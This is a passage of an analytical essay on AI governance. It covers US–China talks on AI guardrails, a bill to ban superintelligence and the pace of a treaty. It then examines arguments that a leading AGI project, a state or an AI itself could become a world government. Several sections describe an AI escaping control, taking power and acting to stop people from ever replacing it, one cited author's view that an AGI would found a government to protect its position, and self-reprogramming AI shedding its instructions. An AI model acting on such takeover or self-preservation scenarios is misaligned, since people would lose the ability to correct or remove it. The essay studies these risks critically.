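On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China to overtake the United States. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he means a deal between the two leaders with no international body, but MIRI's treaty requires such a body, with inspectors in American data centres.

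By the end of November the two countries had held a summit within the period they had set for their next exchange, but reports of it describe promises by the leaders, not officials comparing test results. Their policies on chips were moving away from a treaty. The United States had just tightened its restrictions on AI chips, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw as a test of the improved relations. Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips, and would accept it getting none. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States would normally approve sales to China once inspectors could track the chips.

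Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States does not want to give up its lead and China does not want to agree to stay behind. That could change if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

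### Bills to ban superintelligence

A national law can bind companies without the agreement of a foreign rival. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also stop developers from training or modifying models above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

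The American threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's upper limit, and crossing it triggers a temporary pause rather than a permanent ban. The department could adjust the threshold every year, which would partly address the problem of cheaper training. Deciding when an AI system has surpassed humans in most fields would be harder, and a regulator might recognise such a system only after a company had built it.

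Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee in November. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

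Even if the bill passed, it would bind only people and companies under American law, so it also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). An American ban could make such an agreement easier to reach, because China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. But the United States would also have given up its main bargaining chip before the talks began, which could make an agreement harder to reach.

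British campaigners want a similar law. By the end of 2025, more than a hundred members of both Houses of Parliament had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. But the government did not list a bill on such systems in its AI update of September 2026, and bills from individual members rarely become law without its support. A British ban would apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its American owner could move the work abroad.

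### How quickly a treaty could follow

Thirty-seven months after the Bletchley summit, no government has accepted an international limit on training AI. Much of the delay is political, and political obstacles can disappear quickly. MIRI's draft treaty gives members only 120 days to register and consolidate their chips, although it leaves many technical details for later negotiation.

Suppose nothing more happens until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor then begins serious talks with China. If the talks took 14 months, as long as the founders of the UN needed, the treaty could take effect in March 2030 and the chip register be complete that July. This would still be before the end of 2030, but about three years after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research.

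## An AI project that becomes the world government

Czarnecki, MIRI and the atomic scientists of 1945 all wanted people to found an institution first and then use it to control a dangerous technology. AI could reverse that order. If one project built a superintelligence well ahead of everyone else and kept control of it, the people in charge might be able to govern the world, even if nobody had planned a world government.

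The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AGI and World Government* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They present the text as work in progress, and also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026).

### From a board to a government

The argument assumes that engineers can make an AGI do what they intend, which researchers call alignment. Somebody then has to decide whose intentions count. A developer can write a constitution for its AI, but no document covers every case, and somebody must have the power to change it. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then by default control the AGI and every later system the project built.

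Next, a large intelligence explosion turns the AGI into a superintelligence before anyone else has one. The project gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative.

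The board could still give its power away, for example by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense even if it passed no laws. Once it gave orders to states and enforced them, it would also be a world government, though most people would never have agreed to it.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The AGI does what the project intends | The AI may take over |
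| The intelligence explosion is fast, goes on for long enough and needs little help from outsiders | The project may become rich and influential, but governments adapt and keep their power |
| Rivals neither catch up nor intervene in time | Several states or companies share the power, or fight over it |

MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely but put no number on the whole scenario. If each of the three conditions independently had a 50% chance of holding, the scenario would have a one in eight chance. But the conditions are not independent, because the speed that would put a project far ahead could also make it lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a faster explosion makes a loss of control more likely because developers have less time to be careful.

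### Who should run the project

MacAskill and Hadshar say they weakly prefer that governments, rather than a company, lead the first AGI project. Nobody has tested company boards as a way of governing political power, and an AGI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator. Even if the executive answered to the shareholders, a small group of investors would rule the world.

They also want several governments to share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance that one political movement would bring would-be autocrats to power in all four countries, the risk would be at least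 5%.

MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies to the governing coalition. They doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They add that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases moral diversity much more than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. But the eight countries they have in mind contain about 750 million people, so more than 90% of humanity would have no vote in a body that might rule them.

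Each member's share of the votes would be fixed in advance, so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. This first arrangement would be temporary, because people could design a better one later with the AI's help.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members. Every founder would have a kill switch for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Permanent rules would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

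His model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States held a majority of the votes under its interim rules and gave up that majority under the permanent rules that took effect in 1973. But satellites did not give the United States the means to defeat every other country. A government that controlled a superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate, and the kill switches would help only if the other founders used them before that government found a way to disable them.

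MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that each of these features becomes more attractive if the project might turn into a world government, not that any of them is desirable all things considered. Putting governments in charge, for instance, could concentrate power even more, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. In his own note, MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option.

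A reader of the forum version objected that democracies have never been tested in conditions like these, and that global governance should avoid a single point of failure. Another reader expected officials in control of an AGI to use it for their own benefit, just as company leaders might. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes "internal power grabs" among the emergencies such a project should plan for. But the planners would work for the project, and perhaps for the person grabbing power.

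### An AI that founds the government itself

Ira Straus (2025), an American advocate of world federation, argues in *AI will create a World Government* that an AGI would improve itself so quickly that it could establish its own world government. He thinks it would probably do so, to make the world more stable and protect its own position.

Straus calls this nearly inevitable. He reasons that anything possible must happen eventually, so if AGI is possible, it is bound to come, and soon. But a possible event may never happen. If an event has a 1% chance of happening this year and the chance halves every year, its total chance never exceeds 2%. Even an event that is certain to happen may be centuries away.

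Straus also explains why federalists like himself did not establish a world government first. People adopt a technology at once because they can see its benefits, and they notice the harm later. Rivalry between nations then prevents any of them from slowing down. Since new dangers arrive faster than controls on the old ones, he expects ordinary reform to keep failing. He describes AI as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, but thinks it is necessary anyway.

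WFM-IGP, the federalist movement's own organisation, blames the Cold War for the movement's failure. According to its *Refreshing the Spiritual Aspirations for World Federal Government*, J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had agents watch Einstein because of his federalism. The history of the atomic bomb supports only part of Straus's explanation. Franck and his colleagues described the danger before anyone had used the weapon, so the federalists did not fail for lack of warning. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union explains much more of their failure.

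Straus doubts that fixed instructions would survive once an AGI began to reprogram itself. He would try to give it arguments it would still find convincing, such as that disagreement among different kinds of minds helps it correct its mistakes. Humans would be more like members of an unequal federation than voters in a democracy. Straus concedes that the result could be a totalitarian nightmare, a libertarian paradise or both. Czarnecki proposes a council of technologically enhanced humans whose votes the AGI would respect.

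Persuasion is a weak safeguard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that an AI might reach them and still not act on them. An AI that valued stability would have a reason to prevent nuclear war, but also to prevent people from ever replacing it.

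### A company, a state or an AI

These arguments lead to three different kinds of ruler.

| Ruler | How it would gain power | Who might stop it | The danger if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | It controls the first superintelligence | Its own government | A few executives or investors rule everyone |
| A state or coalition | It builds the superintelligence or takes it from a company | Rival states, or partners within the coalition | One government, or a small group of them, rules the rest |
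| An AI | It escapes human control, or people hand power to it | Perhaps nobody, once it is far more capable than humans | Humans can no longer correct or remove their ruler |

A company is the least likely of the three to succeed by itself, because its government already has an army and can seize the project. The company would also have to turn clever software into factories and robots. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that a doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he later said that a software explosion could make it faster. He concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow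 the world but probably would not.

A country could do so more easily. Davidson argues that after AGI, an economy could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, so bigger economies might grow faster. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years. Suppose two blocs that do not trade start at 60 and 40 and at first grow by 6% and 4% a year, so k is 0.001. After 15 years they would reach 600 and 100, and the larger bloc's share of their combined output would rise from 60% to 86%.

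The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Davidson thinks it could plausibly produce more than half after developing AGI, and then outgrow everyone else if it stopped them from copying its technology. Preventing this copying would be difficult, because American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are.

Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The follower caught up in some runs, but in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, because widespread use of AI produced data and profits that the leader could reinvest. The follower did best when it acted while the gap was still small. Sytsma assumes that AI stays under control,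 so his results don't estimate how often an AI would become the ruler instead.

A winning state might not want to govern everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which other countries accept limits on AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. This would resemble MIRI's treaty, except that the winner could break its promise without consequences.

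### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Power might remain divided among several developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single improvement in AI may be enough for domination. A project might need to be fifteen levels of capability ahead of its rivals rather than one. Rivals could also steal its model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five can reliably keep out the best-equipped states.

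Straus discusses this possibility only briefly. He expects the first AGI to race ahead and stop others from emerging, and thinks a struggle among several would be unstable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, gives a better reason to expect a lasting lead. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to learn them. A head start of years, or possibly months, would then be enough, the commenter thinks, provided other countries did not attack or impose a very strict trade embargo.

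Other countries might well do one or the other. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would start a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But either country might risk a nuclear war if it could see its rival's AI improving itself, as the United States risked one over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attempt to win control of the world could therefore cause the kind of war that a world government is supposed to prevent.

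A government could also act against its own companies without becoming a world government. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the US Marine Corps University website, describes a scenario in which the United States uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI and similar systems, which leads to an "AI Cold War" between rival blocs.

States would have less reason to race if they did not expect the winner to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a scoring system for two countries.

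| Outcome | Score if winning brings domination | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the original scores, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the scores to reflect the dangers of a race and the doubts about domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a country that races does no worse if its rival holds back and scores 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Mutual restraint is stable only if each country trusts the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests when the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence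 exceeds the benefits of supremacy, but concludes that the scope for a moratorium is still limited.

### A government that arrives after the danger

If one project gained overwhelming power, it would not need to persuade great powers to give up their vetoes, so the slow history of the EU and the UN would be a poor guide to how long a world government takes to form. On the earliest forecasts for automated AI research, the project might be in charge before 2030. A world government could therefore appear within four years, although nobody can count on it.

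A world government that began as an AI project would come too late to keep AI under control in the first place, which is what Czarnecki wanted a world government to do. The project would become the government only after it had built a superintelligence and kept control of it, so this government could not protect anyone during that step. It could still stop other developers from building a dangerous system later, and it could enforce rules on viruses or carbon emissions.

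Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence escapes control and, if it does not, a 10% chance that somebody else's later system does. The total risk is 28%. A project that took power and prevented all later escapes would reduce it to 20%. But if the race to be first raised the initial risk to 30%, the total would also be 30%, slightly worse than with no world government. These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of a lasting tyranny.

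Taking power quickly would not make the resulting government legitimate either. Most people Ghassim and Pauli surveyed favoured a democratic world government, but an AI project could take power without asking them.

Rivals could agree to limit the winner's power before they know who the winner will be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains that they might want to because a country could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one side has a superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. The agreement would need a way to bind the winner, such as AI systems that the other side has checked and that refuse orders to break the deal. Nobody has yet shown how to build an AI system of this kind that a rival government would trust.
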